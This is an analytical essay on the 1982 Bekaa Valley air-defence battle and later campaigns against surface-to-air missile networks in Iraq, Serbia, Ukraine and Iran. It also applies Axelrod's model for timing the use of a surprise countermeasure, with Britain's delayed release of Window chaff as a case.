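The largest claim about the battle's effects is that it helped to change the Soviet Union. In *Airpower in 20th Century*, Ivry recalls an official visit to Czechoslovakia in June 1992, where he met the deputy chief of staff, a former commander of its anti-aircraft forces who had been studying in Moscow in 1982. The officer told him that the destruction of the missiles had shocked the Soviet defence establishment and was one of the reasons for glasnost, the policy of openness that Mikhail Gorbachev introduced in the mid-1980s.

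The same story appears in Air & Space Forces Magazine, with the visit dated to 1991. In that version, the Czech general says the battle made the Soviets understand that Western technology was superior and was part of the chain of events that led to the Soviet Union's collapse. Both versions are Ivry's account of what one man told him about ten years after the battle, so they count as a single piece of evidence. The general may also have exaggerated, because he was praising his guest's greatest success.

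He was well placed to know how other officers in Moscow reacted, and other evidence supports him on this. The Soviet Union sent a marshal, Pavel Kutakhov, to Syria to find out what had happened to the missiles, because it feared that NATO could do the same in Eastern Europe. In 1983 the Soviet air force's monthly also analysed the air battles, in the article that RAND studied.

The student's view is weak evidence that the battle contributed to glasnost. A student at a military college had no special knowledge of why political leaders changed course several years later, and those leaders had much larger problems than air defence, including a weak economy and a costly war in Afghanistan. Soviet behaviour after the battle also suggests that the shock was limited. Moscow sent Syria a 20-year-old type of missile with Soviet crews, which it would have been unlikely to do if it had lost faith in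 its missiles, because Israel might have humiliated it again. It seems to have believed, or at least hoped, that better crews would get better results. Ivry writes that he "cannot assess" how much his success contributed to glasnost, and nobody else has given a good reason to think that it contributed much.

### What Israel gained

In June 1982 the army needed the advantage for only 46 hours, from the start of the attack until the ceasefire with Syria at noon on 11 June. In that time Syria could replace some of its batteries but could not stop Israeli aircraft from supporting the army. The aircraft attacked Syrian tanks, and Ivry describes an operation to stop an armoured division coming from the north by night. Israel clearly won the round if the test is whether the loser could reverse the result before it had served its purpose.

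Israel kept its advantage through the summer, although a missile fired from inside Syria shot down one Phantom. The SA-5s then put Israel's large support aircraft at risk but did not stop its fighters from flying over Lebanon. By the end of 1983, Syria had still not shown that it could protect a group of missile batteries from a prepared attack like the one of 9 June. Nobody tried another attack on that scale, so there is no firm date at which Israel's methods stopped working.

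Ivry claims a much longer benefit. In *Airpower in 20th Century* he argues that Israel did not have to fight a major war between 1982 and 2010, partly because destroying the missiles had a deterrent effect. On the evening of the battle, a former commander had warned him that showing Israel's methods could help the enemy prepare for a bigger war, but Ivry thinks the years that followed justified the risk. Fear of the Israeli Air Force probably did make Syria more cautious. But Israel and Syria had also avoided a major war in the nine years before the battle. Peace with Egypt made it unlikely that Syria would have a strong ally in a new war, and after 1991 Syria no longer had the Soviet Union to rearm it. Both would have discouraged Syria from going to war even if its missile batteries had survived.

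The political gains were much smaller. Israel's aims included a Lebanese government that would sign a peace treaty, and during the fighting it also hoped to push the Syrian army out of Lebanon. *Airpower in 20th Century* describes the end of the war as a total defeat for Syria and the PLO, with Israel holding half of Lebanon. Israel forced the PLO out of Beirut, but by May 1984 the CIA and its partner agencies were describing Syria's "rapid recovery" and its stronger political position in Lebanon. In Israel, many civilians had demonstrated against the war and a significant number of reservists had refused to serve in it.

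Lebanon signed an agreement with Israel in May 1983, but Syria opposed it and backed the militias fighting the Lebanese government. The American part of the Multinational Force left in February 1984. The next month, President Amin Gemayel went to Damascus and agreed to cancel the agreement (CIA, *Syria's Strategy and Assets in Lebanon*, 1984). By September 1984, Syria was the dominant foreign power in Lebanon. It had about 45,000 troops there and still held the Bekaa Valley.

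## Whether the method works against a forewarned or disciplined defender

Other air forces soon had reason to try the Israeli method, and by then its outline was publicly known. Trade magazines described the drones, decoys and jammers within about a year, and by 1988 a US Air Force staff college had a case study of the battle.

Israel's method should have failed against later defenders who had read about the battle if its success depended on surprise, and against crews who hid their batteries and kept their radars off if it depended on Syrian carelessness. Iraq in 1991, Serbia in 1999 and Iran since 2024 provide some evidence on both points. In Ukraine in 2022, the attacker was the careless side.

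### Destroying a battery and silencing it

The counts from these campaigns mean little unless they separate destroyed batteries from silenced ones, which have switched off their radars or gone into hiding and can fire again when the danger passes. Aircraft overhead are about equally safe either way. But the attacker has to suppress a silenced battery again on every raid, which requires an escort of jammers and anti-radiation missiles each time.

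If keeping one battery silent takes four sorties a day, and finding and destroying it takes 40, silencing it takes fewer sorties in a war of less than ten days. If the crew hides so well that destroying the battery takes 200 sorties, that limit rises to 50 days. These figures are invented, but they help explain why Ivry could stop with six batteries only "paralysed". His army needed the advantage for 46 hours. An attacker who expects to fly for months has more reason to destroy the batteries.

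### Iraq, January 1991

On 17 January 1991 a US-led coalition began bombing Iraq to drive it out of Kuwait. Iraq was the Soviet Union's main military client, and Lambeth (1992) notes in *Desert Storm and Its Meaning* that it had a Soviet way of fighting as well as Soviet weapons. Iraqi officers had had more than eight years to study the Bekaa attack.

The coalition planned to trick Iraqi crews into switching on their radars, as Israel had done to Syrian crews, and then attack the radars. The US Air Force acquired 44 BQM-74C target drones and refitted them as decoys, according to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Northrop BQM-74C*. Arms Control Wonk's *Scathe Mean in Desert Storm* (2015) gives the operation's code name as Scathe Mean.

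The most detailed figures come from dstorm.eu, an enthusiasts' site. Two teams with six launchers each arrived near the Iraqi border in October 1990, one to cover Baghdad and the other Basra and Kuwait City. On the opening night, after stealth aircraft and cruise missiles had struck, the teams launched 37 drones, generally in groups of three, as a diversion for the second wave. The drones flew more than 500 kilometres, and Iraqi aircraft intercepted only one group. American pilots also released smaller decoys. West Point's map *Iraq and Vicinity First Night Attacks as Planned* (2025) marks several decoy groups alongside the aircraft assigned to suppression.

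Coalition sensors logged nearly 100 radar transmissions in the first four hours of the 1991 Gulf War, and within 24 hours coalition aircraft had fired more than 500 HARMs, which are fast American anti-radiation missiles. Both figures come from Lambeth's *Kosovo and the Continuing SEAD Challenge* (2002), an article drawn from his RAND study of the Kosovo war (SEAD stands for suppression of enemy air defences). According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, a HARM keeps flying towards a radar's last known position if the crew switches off. Switching off therefore protected an Iraqi crew less than it might have protected a Syrian one.

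By the sixth day Iraqi radar transmissions had fallen by 95 per cent. The coalition then began destroying the silent sites with bombs and guided missiles. It went through the same stages as Israel had in the Bekaa, but took about a week instead of an afternoon.

The 95 per cent figure measures how far Iraqi radars fell silent. Lambeth doesn't count the batteries destroyed, though he writes that the defences never recovered. The usual figure for coalition aeroplanes lost to Iraqi fire is about 40 in six weeks, many of them to guns and heat-seeking missiles that need no radar. The air force museum credits the drones with significantly reducing these losses. That is plausible but hard to check, because the coalition used stealth aircraft, jamming and hundreds of HARMs on the same night.

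Desert Storm is good evidence that the method still worked after it had been publicised, but weaker evidence that it works against a capable defender. By Lambeth's account, Baghdad had the densest air defences of any city except Moscow, but From Balloons to Drones' *Looking Back at Iraqi Air Defences during Operation DESERT STORM* questions whether the Iraqi defences were ever as lethal as people had expected.

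Russian analysts also studied the result, and Lambeth's 1992 report lists among their public conclusions that the Soviet concept of dense, overlapping air defences had serious vulnerabilities. Lambeth adds that Moscow had had earlier chances to learn from its clients' wars in the Middle East. Yet nearly nine years after the Bekaa, Iraq still relied on a dense network whose crews switched on their radars when decoys approached, which suggests that retraining an air-defence force to withstand such an attack is much harder than understanding how the attack works.

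### Serbia, 1999

Serbian crews had learned more by 1999, when NATO bombed Serbia for 78 days to make its forces leave Kosovo. Air Power Australia reports that the Serbs had absorbed the lessons of the 1991 Iraq war. Lambeth traces their tactics to Iraq, where crews worked out how to survive under the no-fly zones that Western aircraft patrolled after that war. Defenders therefore did find an effective answer to the methods of 1991, but only after years of practice against the aircraft that used them.

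The core of the Serbian force resembled the defences Ivry had faced in 1982. DVIDS, an American military news service, counts 16 SA-3 battalions, about 25 SA-6 batteries and three battalions of the older SA-2. Before the first raids, NATO received reports that most of the SA-3s and SA-6s had left their known garrisons. Once the bombing began, SA-6 crews would fire and then move before NATO could respond.

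They also transmitted very little. The commander of an American jamming detachment said that Serbian crews would switch on a radar for 20 seconds and then shut it down to avoid a HARM. They could do this because buried telephone lines and underground command posts connected them to radars elsewhere. NATO never let its air commanders attack the most troublesome early-warning radars, which were in Montenegro, so the crews usually knew when a raid was coming. Syrian crews in 1982 had no comparable source of warning that was safe from Israeli jamming or bombing.

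Twenty seconds is about half the time an SA-6 crew needs even for a close-range ambush, so a crew that always switched off that soon would have survived but could not have guided a missile. The firing record fits this, since Serbia fired more than 800 surface-to-air missiles, including 477 SA-6s, and Lambeth writes that perhaps as many as a third of the launches were guided.

Those missiles shot down two piloted aircraft, a stealth F-117 and an F-16. Air Force Materiel Command credits neither loss to the SA-6. If crews guided a third of the 800 missiles and fired two or three at each target, they succeeded in about one engagement in 50. At that rate, 15 SA-6 batteries that each tried one ambush a day would shoot down an aircraft about every three days. Disciplined Syrian crews might therefore have succeeded less often than the one ambush in ten supposed earlier. But NATO had better protection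 than Israel had in 1982, including 1,479 small decoys towed by American aircraft.

NATO did little better against the batteries. It used 48 F-16s equipped for suppression and 30 jamming aircraft, and fired at least 743 HARMs, more than half of them pre-emptively. When an F-16 waited for a battery to launch first, its HARM always arrived too late to save the aircraft under attack. In the last week of the war, NATO could confirm that it had destroyed only three of about 25 SA-6 batteries. The real number may be higher, because a HARM can wreck a radar vehicle and leave the rest of the battery looking intact. The count also leaves out the SA-3s, which take longer to move and so may have fared worse.

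On the fourth night, a Serbian SA-3 crew shot down an F-117, the first stealth aircraft lost in combat. Lambeth, relying partly on press reports, lists several NATO errors that helped the crew. F-117s had flown much the same route on four nights in a row. The supporting jammer was 80 to 100 miles away, too far to protect the aircraft well, and commanders had recalled the F-16s carrying HARMs. Spotters in Italy had probably reported the take-off. The crew benefited from NATO's habits much as Israel had benefited from Syria's in 1982.

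The 1999 air war over Serbia tested a prepared attacker against disciplined crews, which the Bekaa battle could not do. Most of Serbia's mobile batteries probably survived, which fits the view that Syrian mistakes decided the 1982 battle. But NATO's aircraft kept flying and won the war, so the result also fits the view that Israeli preparation was decisive.

The surviving threat was minor if measured by losses, since losing two aircraft in 78 days did little to hinder NATO's campaign. But NATO's fighters had to stay above 15,000 feet for most of the war, mainly because of guns and shoulder-fired missiles. The radar-guided batteries also kept surveillance aircraft at a distance, and NATO had to keep assigning suppression aircraft to its raids long after planners had expected to use them elsewhere.

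Restrictions on NATO's routes and targets helped the Serbian crews, as did the absence of a ground invasion. Lieutenant General Michael Short, who ran the air campaign, concluded that the crews were trying to survive and would not risk death to shoot down an aeroplane. They could make that choice because NATO rarely found and hit Serbian troops from the air. Lambeth thinks that if it had, the Serbian army would have demanded a more aggressive defence, which would have led to heavier losses on both sides. The Syrian army was in that position in 1982, under attack and in need of cover.

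### Ukraine and a careless attacker

Russia began its invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 by trying to break a Soviet-style air defence with missiles and aircraft. *Air Superiority in the Twenty-First Century*, a study from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares this campaign with Israel's war on Iran in 2025. Russia hit more than 75 per cent of Ukraine's air-defence sites in the first few days. But the United States had warned Ukraine, which moved most of its mobile systems shortly before the strikes and saved about 90 per cent of them. Russian missiles hit some positions that the Ukrainians had left years earlier.

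In Ukraine in 2022, Russia made the same mistake that Israel had made in October 1973, although Russia had much longer to prepare. Russian planners updated their targets every 24 hours and seem to have assumed that every strike had worked. Jamming silenced many Ukrainian batteries at first, but it also disrupted Russian radios so badly that Russia had to reduce it. By the ninth day Ukraine had rebuilt part of its network, and by early April Russia had in effect stopped trying to enter Ukrainian airspace.

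Ukraine's crews also had a missile system that was easier to hide than the SA-6. Each Buk launch vehicle carries its own radar and can fight alone, whereas an SA-6 battery cannot fight without its single radar vehicle. Ukraine split its Buk units into small teams that fired and then moved.

CSIS does not attribute the outcome to dispersal alone. Russia mostly sent single aircraft, and CSIS thinks small teams might have failed against the large mixed formations Israel uses. The case therefore confirms that a poorly informed attacker fails against a disciplined defender, as both explanations of 1982 predict.

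### Iran, 2024 to June 2025

Iran had as much warning as any defender. Israel struck it in April and October 2024, attacked for 12 days in June 2025, and joined the United States in another war from 28 February 2026. Between attacks, Iran had a chance to study Israeli methods and repair its defences.

The first strikes were aimed at Iran's S-300s, long-range Russian missile systems. Lair (2025) writes in *Shallow Ramparts* that Israel hit the radar of the S-300 battery near Isfahan in April 2024. After the October strikes, an official told Fox News that Israel had destroyed the other three batteries, according to Ynet's *Israel disables most of Iran's air defenses, official says*. Lair found little hard evidence for this. Most S-300 sites were empty afterwards, but Iran may have moved the batteries. Army Technology reports that Israel destroyed more S-300 components in June 2025, so some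 had probably survived.

Israel had studied the S-300 for years. CSIS dates Israeli training against the system to 2007, and Army Technology describes exercises in 2015 with Greece, which had operated an earlier version. Iran's home-built systems were less familiar. *Operation Rising Lion* (Wald, Fox and colleagues, 2025) reports that Israeli planners were unsure how many of them worked. Some tracked aircraft only by camera, so they gave off no radar signal to record. The report comes from JINSA, an American institute that favours close ties with Israel, and relies heavily on interviews with Israeli officials.

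For two weeks before the June attack, Israel provoked nightly alerts that ended without a strike, much as its border exercises had worn down the Syrians before 1982.

The attack began partly inside Iran. Israeli agents had smuggled in drones and guided missiles and hidden them near important radars and batteries. A long-range battery can engage an approaching bomber, but CSIS notes that it cannot defend against a swarm of small drones launched from close by. The drones did not have to pass through the outer defences, and crews could not protect a radar by keeping it off if the attackers already knew its location. Other strikes killed the commanders of Iran's missile and air-defence forces within minutes.

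About 200 Israeli fighters joined the opening attacks on Iran, using more than 330 weapons against over 100 targets, according to FPRI's *Rising Lion's Air Offensive* (2026). Large drones stayed over Iran for up to 15 hours. They forced crews to use up missiles and reveal hidden launchers, so they served as both scouts and decoys, roles that separate aircraft had filled in 1982. When Iran moved replacement batteries towards Tehran, Israel destroyed them on the road.

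Iranian crews had not adopted most of what had worked for the Serbs. Layton (2026), in *Middle power offensive air operations*, describes batteries that rarely moved and were poorly connected to each other, and crews unskilled at switching their radars on and off. Lair cites an analysis, made shortly before the war, of footage from a command post near the Natanz nuclear site. The early-warning radars there did not feed directly into the missile batteries, so operators lost time passing on each contact. A crew in that position cannot safely wait with its radar off, because the warning may come too late.

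Israel announced control of the air on the fourth day and lost no piloted aircraft in about 1,400 long-range sorties against Iran. If every sortie had carried a 0.2 per cent risk of loss, Israel would have had about a 6 per cent chance of losing none. Wald and colleagues report that Iran fired missiles at piloted aircraft only twice, and CSIS quotes an Israeli navigator who says it never did. Iran did better against drones. Israel lost ten, eight of them to missiles.

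The damage to the batteries is much less certain than the freedom of the aircraft.

| Claim | Where it comes from | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Israel had disabled all four S-300 batteries by October 2024 | Unnamed officials | Most sites were empty, but Israel reportedly hit more S-300 parts in 2025 |
| Israel destroyed about 80 of 100 missile systems and 70 radars in the areas it attacked in June 2025 | Israeli press figures that Layton repeats | The regular army's deputy for operations admitted damage but said Iran had replaced the losses |
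| Israel destroyed about half of Iran's most advanced mobile systems in June 2025, and about 92 per cent by some point in the 2026 war | The Jerusalem Post | Iran was still shooting down drones in September 2026 |

The second and third claims do not contradict each other, because one covers all the systems in part of the country and the other covers a single type. Neither has been independently confirmed. The best outside judgement comes from Justin Bronk of the Royal United Services Institute in London, quoted in the Financial Times' *Military briefing* (2025). He called the network "heavily degraded" because Israel could fly fighters and slow drones over Iran every day. Those flights are evidence that the defences were silent, but they do not establish that destruction was the cause.

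On the first day, the Institute for the Study of War (2025) expected that destroying parts of the system would disrupt it only temporarily. Israel seems to have agreed, since FPRI's chronology shows Israeli aircraft still attacking radars and missile launchers on 22 June, six days after Israel announced that it controlled the air.

### Iran in 2026

Iran had eight months to prepare before the next attack. The Americans and Israelis again controlled much of the air within days, though their claims varied. General Dan Caine, chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, spoke of "local air superiority", according to FDD's Long War Journal (2026). Armed Forces Press (2026) described the control as near-complete. Caine's phrase is more cautious and fits an attacker who has opened routes to its targets without clearing air defences from the whole country.

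Scanlon (2026) reports in *US aircraft lost or damaged in Iran war nearly doubles* that by 7 October the Congressional Research Service had counted 81 American aircraft lost or damaged. Most of the total has little to do with missile batteries firing at piloted aircraft, so the count alone does not show that Iran's air defences had revived. An itemised list in HuffPost Greece includes three F-15s lost to friendly fire over Kuwait, aircraft that Iranian attacks damaged on the ground, and two transports that American forces destroyed themselves during a rescue. The largest entry is at least 45 MQ-9 drones, with no breakdown of the causes.

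Iranian fire brought down at least two piloted American aircraft, an F-15 over Iran and an A-10, both in early April, and reportedly damaged an F-35. By then, American aircraft had made more than 12,000 combat flights, according to Airforce Technology's *How many aircraft has the US lost in Iran war?* Some of those flights did not enter Iran, so the risk to those that did was higher than these figures suggest, but still far below the Israeli loss rate in 1973.

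Drones fared much worse. Iran shot down an American MQ-1 in May and at least two more in September, over six months into the war. Iran therefore still had some working air defences after two campaigns in which the attackers claimed to have wrecked them, and these defences were dangerous to slow aircraft. An attacker that uses drones to find and watch the batteries, as Israel did in 1982, has to keep replacing the drones it loses.

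### What the comparison supports

| Campaign | Defender's warning | Radar discipline | Batteries destroyed | Piloted aircraft lost to the defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bekaa, 9 June 1982 | Israel had threatened to attack for a year | Poor | 17 to 19 of 19 by most counts | None |
| Iraq, 1991 | Method public for over eight years | Poor, then near silence | No reliable count | About 40 in six weeks |
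| Serbia, 1999 | Had studied Iraq's defeat | Good | 3 of about 25 SA-6s confirmed | 2 in 78 days |
| Ukraine, early 2022 | American warning | Good | About 10% of mobile systems | Several in the opening weeks |
| Iran, June 2025 | Two Israeli raids in 2024 | Poor | About 80 of 100, by Israeli figures | None in 12 days |
| Iran, 2026 | War the year before | Unclear | 92% of one type, by an Israeli report | At least 2 American |

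Iraq and Iran both lost control of their skies to a method they could have read about. The attacker's current knowledge of the particular defender seems to matter more than whether the defender knows the method. Russia had months to study Ukraine and struck most of the sites on its list, but too many batteries had already left. Israel followed Iranian batteries closely enough to hit them on the road. NATO knew the SA-6 as well as any Western force could, but still struggled because it rarely knew where the batteries were on a given night.

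Disciplined crews saved most of their mobile batteries in Serbia and Ukraine, but they kept the attacker out of the sky only in Ukraine, where Russia was also badly prepared. Serbian crews could seldom both survive and fire effectively against NATO.

Stealth could explain the pattern about as well as intelligence does, except that Israel won in 1982 without it. The attackers in Iraq, Serbia and Iran all had stealth aircraft, and Wald and colleagues report that no Israeli aircraft entered Iran in 2025 unless F-35s led the way. Russia kept its newest stealth fighter out of Ukraine. Fleet size explains less, since Russia used about 350 combat aircraft against Ukraine, more than the 240 or so that Israel has.

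Terrain and war aims also differed. Serbia's mountains hid batteries from American radar aircraft, while its poor roads limited where the crews could drive. Israel had to fly some 1,500 kilometres to reach Tehran, but it needed control of the air for less than two weeks. It still did not achieve everything it wanted. Layton notes that suppressing the air defences left less effort for attacking Iran's missile factories, which were making 300 missiles a month half a year later.

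The attackers also chose when to start each of these campaigns. An air force that doubts it can beat a defence usually avoids attacking or waits, so the record probably makes suppression look easier than it is.

Publication harmed particular tools more than the general method. CSIS expects other countries to copy Israel's attack from inside Iran, but notes that Israel would have to rebuild its network of agents and hidden weapons before repeating it. Iranian investigators have found some of the launchers and now know what to look for.

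## Whether to use a surprise countermeasure or save it

At a briefing on the evening of 9 June 1982, a former commander warned Ivry that showing Israel's methods in a limited war could help its enemies prepare for a bigger one. Ivry recalls in *Airpower in 20th Century* that this was the only criticism at the briefing, and he had thought about the problem a good deal before the war.

He answers that the air force did its best to hide its methods, but the defeat of the missiles was plain to see. In his view that visible defeat deterred Syria, which made the exposure worthwhile. He concludes that an air force attacking missile batteries should use its best means, because the most complete success deters the most. On this reasoning, a partial success would have been the worst result, since it would have revealed the methods to Syria without deterring it.

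Ivry's evidence is that Israel fought no major war between 1982 and 2010. Israel and Syria had fought four wars in the 34 years up to 1982, and at that rate the chance of 28 years without another is about 4 per cent. Something probably made war less likely, but peace with Egypt and Syria's loss of Soviet support could explain this just as well as fear of the Israeli Air Force could. Any deterrence also worked only on states. Israel's war in Lebanon continued, and in 2006 it fought Hezbollah, a Lebanese militia that had no missile batteries like Syria's to lose.

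The long peace doesn't show that the critic was wrong, either, because he was worried about what would happen in a big war, and there wasn't one.

### The E-2C as a cover story

To deter Syria, Israel needed Syria to know that its missiles would lose, but not why, so it publicised the E-2C radar aircraft as a cover story. Ivry writes that some countries came to believe the aircraft was the main reason for the victory. But it was designed for use over the sea and had many difficulties over land, and Israel later made every effort to sell it. Anyone who believed the story would have worked on jamming or shooting down a large radar aircraft and looked less closely for whatever Israel was hiding.

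This weakens Clary's emphasis on the E-2C, because the trade magazines he relied on may all have repeated Israeli publicity. But a cover story works best when partly true, and the E-2C probably did help direct the Israeli fighters. It is much less likely to have mattered in the attack on the batteries, which drones had already found.

Ivry's admission also raises doubt about the rest of the public record. The drones were widely publicized too, and nobody outside the air force can tell whether Israel encouraged that publicity for the same reason.

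### A rule for choosing the moment

The political scientist Robert Axelrod had already studied the problem that worried Ivry's critic. *The Rational Timing of Surprise* (Axelrod, 1979) groups double agents, broken codes, spies and new weapons together because using any of them risks revealing it. The owner has to decide whether to take that risk now or wait for a more important occasion.

He illustrates the choice with a dice game. His figures fit a game in which each roll costs $3.50 and the player, on stopping, wins $3 for every point on the last roll. A player who always stops after the first roll gains $7 on average. One who waits for a six loses $3 on average, because a six takes an average of six rolls. The best policy is to stop at a three or higher, which gains $8.25 on average. Waiting for a better roll increases the expected gain only up to a point, so the player needs to set a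 threshold in advance.

Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, adapted the model to secret ways of breaking into computer systems. It uses five quantities:

- *s*, the stakes: what the countermeasure would gain if its owner used it now. The owner knows today's stakes, but knows only how likely various stakes are in future.
- *w*, the discount: how much a gain in the next period is worth compared with the same gain today. Axelrod and Iliev call 0.9 typical for a year.
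- *P*, persistence: the chance that an unused countermeasure will still work in the next period.
- *S*, survival after use: the chance that it will still work in the next period after its owner has used it. Axelrod and Iliev call this "stealth", but a method can also survive in full view if the opponent is slow to respond.
- *V*, the value of having a working countermeasure, before the owner knows the stakes.

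An owner who uses the countermeasure now gains *s*, and still has a working countermeasure in the next period with probability *S*. The total is *s* + *wSV*. An owner who waits gains nothing now but keeps it with probability *P*, which is worth *wPV*. Using it is therefore better when *s* + *wSV* is at least *wPV*, or

*s* ≥ *T*, where *T* = *w*(*P* − *S*)*V*.

The threshold *T* is the future value the owner gives up by using the countermeasure. It depends on the difference between *P* and *S*, so a countermeasure that will soon stop working even if unused is hardly worth saving.

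To find *V*, suppose that the stakes in each period are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The owner can always wait, which is worth *wPV*. Using the countermeasure adds something only when the stakes exceed *T*. That happens with probability 1 − *T*, and the average excess is then (1 − *T*)/2. So *V* = *wPV* + (1 − *T*)²/2, or

*V*(1 − *wP*) = (1 − *T*)²/2.

With *w* = 0.9, *P* = 0.9 and *S* = 0.1, the threshold *T* is 0.72*V*, and the equation becomes 0.19*V* = (1 − 0.72*V*)²/2. The solution is *V* ≈ 0.68, so *T* ≈ 0.49. The owner should use the countermeasure in about half of all periods.

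| Persistence *P* | Survival after use *S* | Value *V* | Threshold *T* | Share of periods in which to use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.68 | 0.49 | 51% |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.57 | 0.21 | 79% |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.04 | 0.37 | 63% |

*Illustrative figures with w = 0.9.*

If persistence falls to 0.5 because the opponent often changes its equipment, the threshold drops to 0.21 and the owner should use the countermeasure on most occasions. An owner who never waited would get a value of 0.55 in the first two cases. Waiting for the right moment raises that value by about 24 per cent when persistence is 0.9, but by only 4 per cent when it is 0.5.

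A countermeasure is more valuable if it is more likely to remain effective after use, but the threshold for using it is lower because the user risks losing less. A good cover story raises the chance that it remains effective.

Rare, very large stakes raise the threshold for using a countermeasure. In one of Axelrod and Iliev's cases, a die sets the stakes from 1 to 6, *w* and *P* are 0.9, and *S* is 0.45. The owner should act when the stakes are 3 or more. If the stakes instead double with each face of the die, from 1 to 32, then by the same calculation the owner should wait for 16 or 32.

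One of Axelrod and Iliev's cases resembles a weapon that everyone can see. In September 2010, after Japan detained the captain of a Chinese trawler, China stopped exporting rare earths, minerals that electronics makers need. China controlled 97 per cent of world exports, and Japan released the captain within three days. Japan, the United States and others then invested in production outside China. The threat would probably have lasted for years if China had not used it, and Axelrod and Iliev conclude that China should have waited for higher stakes.

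An academic blogging at the University of Kent objected that users of the model have to guess the probabilities and then measure things that nobody can measure. This is a fair criticism of any precise threshold, and Axelrod and Iliev leave the estimation of these quantities to later research. But people who disagree about a decision can still use the rule to find out which of their guesses differ.

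### Was Israel right to use its methods in 1982?

Parts of the Israeli system would stay useful for very different lengths of time. A battery's recorded position might be wrong within hours. The library of radar signals would be good until Syria changed its radars or frequencies. The planning software, the trained crews and the practice of combining many tools could last for years. The intelligence was therefore worth using quickly, and the critic's worry makes most sense for the general method.

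Suppose the method had a 90 per cent chance of staying secret and effective through each year it went unused. Its chance of lasting nine years, the gap between the wars of 1973 and 1982, would be 0.9⁹, or about 39 per cent. Suppose also that the method would certainly be useless once Israel had used it. Leaving aside any discount for time, to justify saving it the critic would have to believe that success against the missiles in the next big war would be worth more than 2.6 times as much as success in Lebanon. If there was only an even chance of such a war, the threshold would rise to 5.2 times. If using the method in 1982 also left it with half the chance of working later that it would have had unused, the threshold would be about 10 times.

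These numbers are invented to make the disagreement clearer. Winning a war for Israel's survival might easily have mattered more than five times as much as having more freedom to operate over Lebanon, so the critic could have been right given what was known at the time. Later events favoured Ivry, because the method remained more effective after its use than the critic had feared. Israel was still destroying Syrian batteries in Lebanon months afterwards, and a coalition used similar methods against Iraq in 1991.

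The stakes in 1982 are harder to judge. The missiles had limited Israel's freedom in the air only "somewhat", by Ivry's account in *Airpower in 20th Century*, and only over eastern Lebanon. The fighting also stayed inside Lebanon. But Axelrod points out that the stakes depend on both the event's general importance and how much the resource helps in it. A method of destroying missile batteries was much more useful on 9 June, when Israel's army was fighting Syrian troops covered by those missiles, than in the spring of 1981.

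Israel's failure to attack that spring gave its drones a year to record Syrian signals, which improved its countermeasure. The model leaves out this kind of benefit because in it an unused countermeasure can only keep working or stop working.

### Britain and the chaff it would not drop

Britain faced the same choice with chaff in the Second World War, and its records are open to the public. Churchill, in *The Hinge of Fate*, traces the idea to 1937, when the physicist Frederick Lindemann suggested scattering strips of tinfoil to imitate bombers on enemy radar. Secret trials early in 1942 succeeded. The strips, codenamed Window, were paper with metal on one side, cut to a length that gave a strong echo on German radar.

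The Chiefs of Staff approved Window in April 1942. Lindemann, by then Lord Cherwell, pointed out that the strips would also confuse the radars that night fighters carried. If German bombers copied the idea, British fighters would be unable to find them. The Chiefs of Staff therefore withdrew their permission. The official history, *The Strategic Air Offensive Against Germany 1939-1945* (Webster and Frankland, 1961), describes the sixteen-month delay that followed.

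The secret was poorly kept from the start. Airmen gossiped about Window, and the Daily Mirror printed a cartoon inspired by it. In October 1942 British intelligence reported that the Germans certainly understood the principle. Sir Henry Tizard, a senior government scientist, thought this settled the matter, but the decision was put off again at a meeting the next month. Sir Arthur Harris, the commander of Britain's bombers, sent a deputy who did not press for Window.

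By spring 1943 the Air Staff estimated that Window would save about a third of the bombers that German defences shot down. Between 1 April and 14 July Britain lost 858 bombers over Europe, while Germany lost 27 in its own raids. The Chiefs of Staff told a conference on 15 July that Window might have saved 286 of the British aircraft. Herbert Morrison, the minister responsible for civil defence, still feared for British cities. Churchill took personal responsibility, and the conference allowed Window to be used from 23 July.

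The figure of 286 is exactly a third of 858, so it came from applying a forecast to a total rather than from a count. It is also accurate only if Window would have worked equally well for the whole three and a half months, and the first raids, on Hamburg, suggest that it would not have.

| Night in 1943 | Bombers sent | Bombers lost | Loss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 July | 791 | 12 | 1.5% |
| 27 July | 787 | 17 | 2.2% |
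| 29 July | 777 | 30 | 3.9% |
| 2 August | 740 | 30 | 4.1% |

*Calculated from the numbers in Webster and Frankland.*

Until then, German controllers had used ground radar to steer single fighters towards single bombers. On the first night the bombers dropped 92 million strips, which made about 750 aircraft look like 11,000, according to *To What Extent Did Royal Air Force Employment of Electronic Warfare Contribute*, an essay by O'Dell, a Royal Air Force officer. Searchlights waved aimlessly, and the controllers could not pick out a bomber for their fighters to attack. The four raids killed tens of thousands of people.

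The Germans began to adapt by the second Hamburg raid. Controllers stopped steering individual fighters and instead broadcast the course and height of the whole bomber stream, which the strips helped to reveal. Pilots joined the stream and looked for bombers by eye. Violent storms may have caused some of the losses on the last raid, so the figures in the table may overstate how well this worked. But on 17 August, 24 days after the first use of Window, a raid on the rocket research site at Peenemünde lost 7 per cent of its aircraft. By early 1944 most German night fighters had a new radar on a frequency that Window did not affect.

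Churchill claims that British losses fell by nearly half for some months and never returned to their earlier level. Neither claim fits the official figures well. Webster and Frankland put the loss rate at 4.7 per cent in the campaign before Hamburg and 4.1 per cent in the four months after Window appeared. At the old rate, the British would have lost about 800 bombers in the 17,021 flights of those four months, instead of 695. Window probably saved more than these 100 or so bombers, because the raids were going deeper into Germany and the old rate was likely to rise. If the rate had risen to 6 per cent without Window, the British would have lost over 300 more bombers than they did. But by January 1944 losses had reached 6.3 per cent, and on 30 March a raid on Nuremberg lost 95 of 795 aircraft. O'Dell attributes some of these losses to German equipment that homed on the bombers' own radars,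 so German countermeasures to Window did not cause all of them.

Window kept most of its effect on gun radars for at least eight months, while the fighters began to find a way round it in days. On 24 March 1944, when strong winds scattered the strips and the bombers, radar-guided guns caused 50 of the 72 losses. How long Window remained useful after its first use therefore depended on which defence it was used against.

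### Did Britain wait too long?

Britain mainly feared that Germany would copy Window, not that Window would stop working. If *c* is the expected damage from German imitation, the gain from using Window is *s* − *c*, and Britain should have acted once that exceeded the threshold. The stakes rose as Britain sent more bombers, and the danger fell as Germany's bomber force shrank. In June 1943 the Air Ministry halved its estimate of the largest raid Germany's long-range bombers could make, to between 75 and 100 aircraft. The head of the air force, Sir Charles Portal, calculated that if Window had been in use since April, Britain would have saved 230 bombers and Germany 16.

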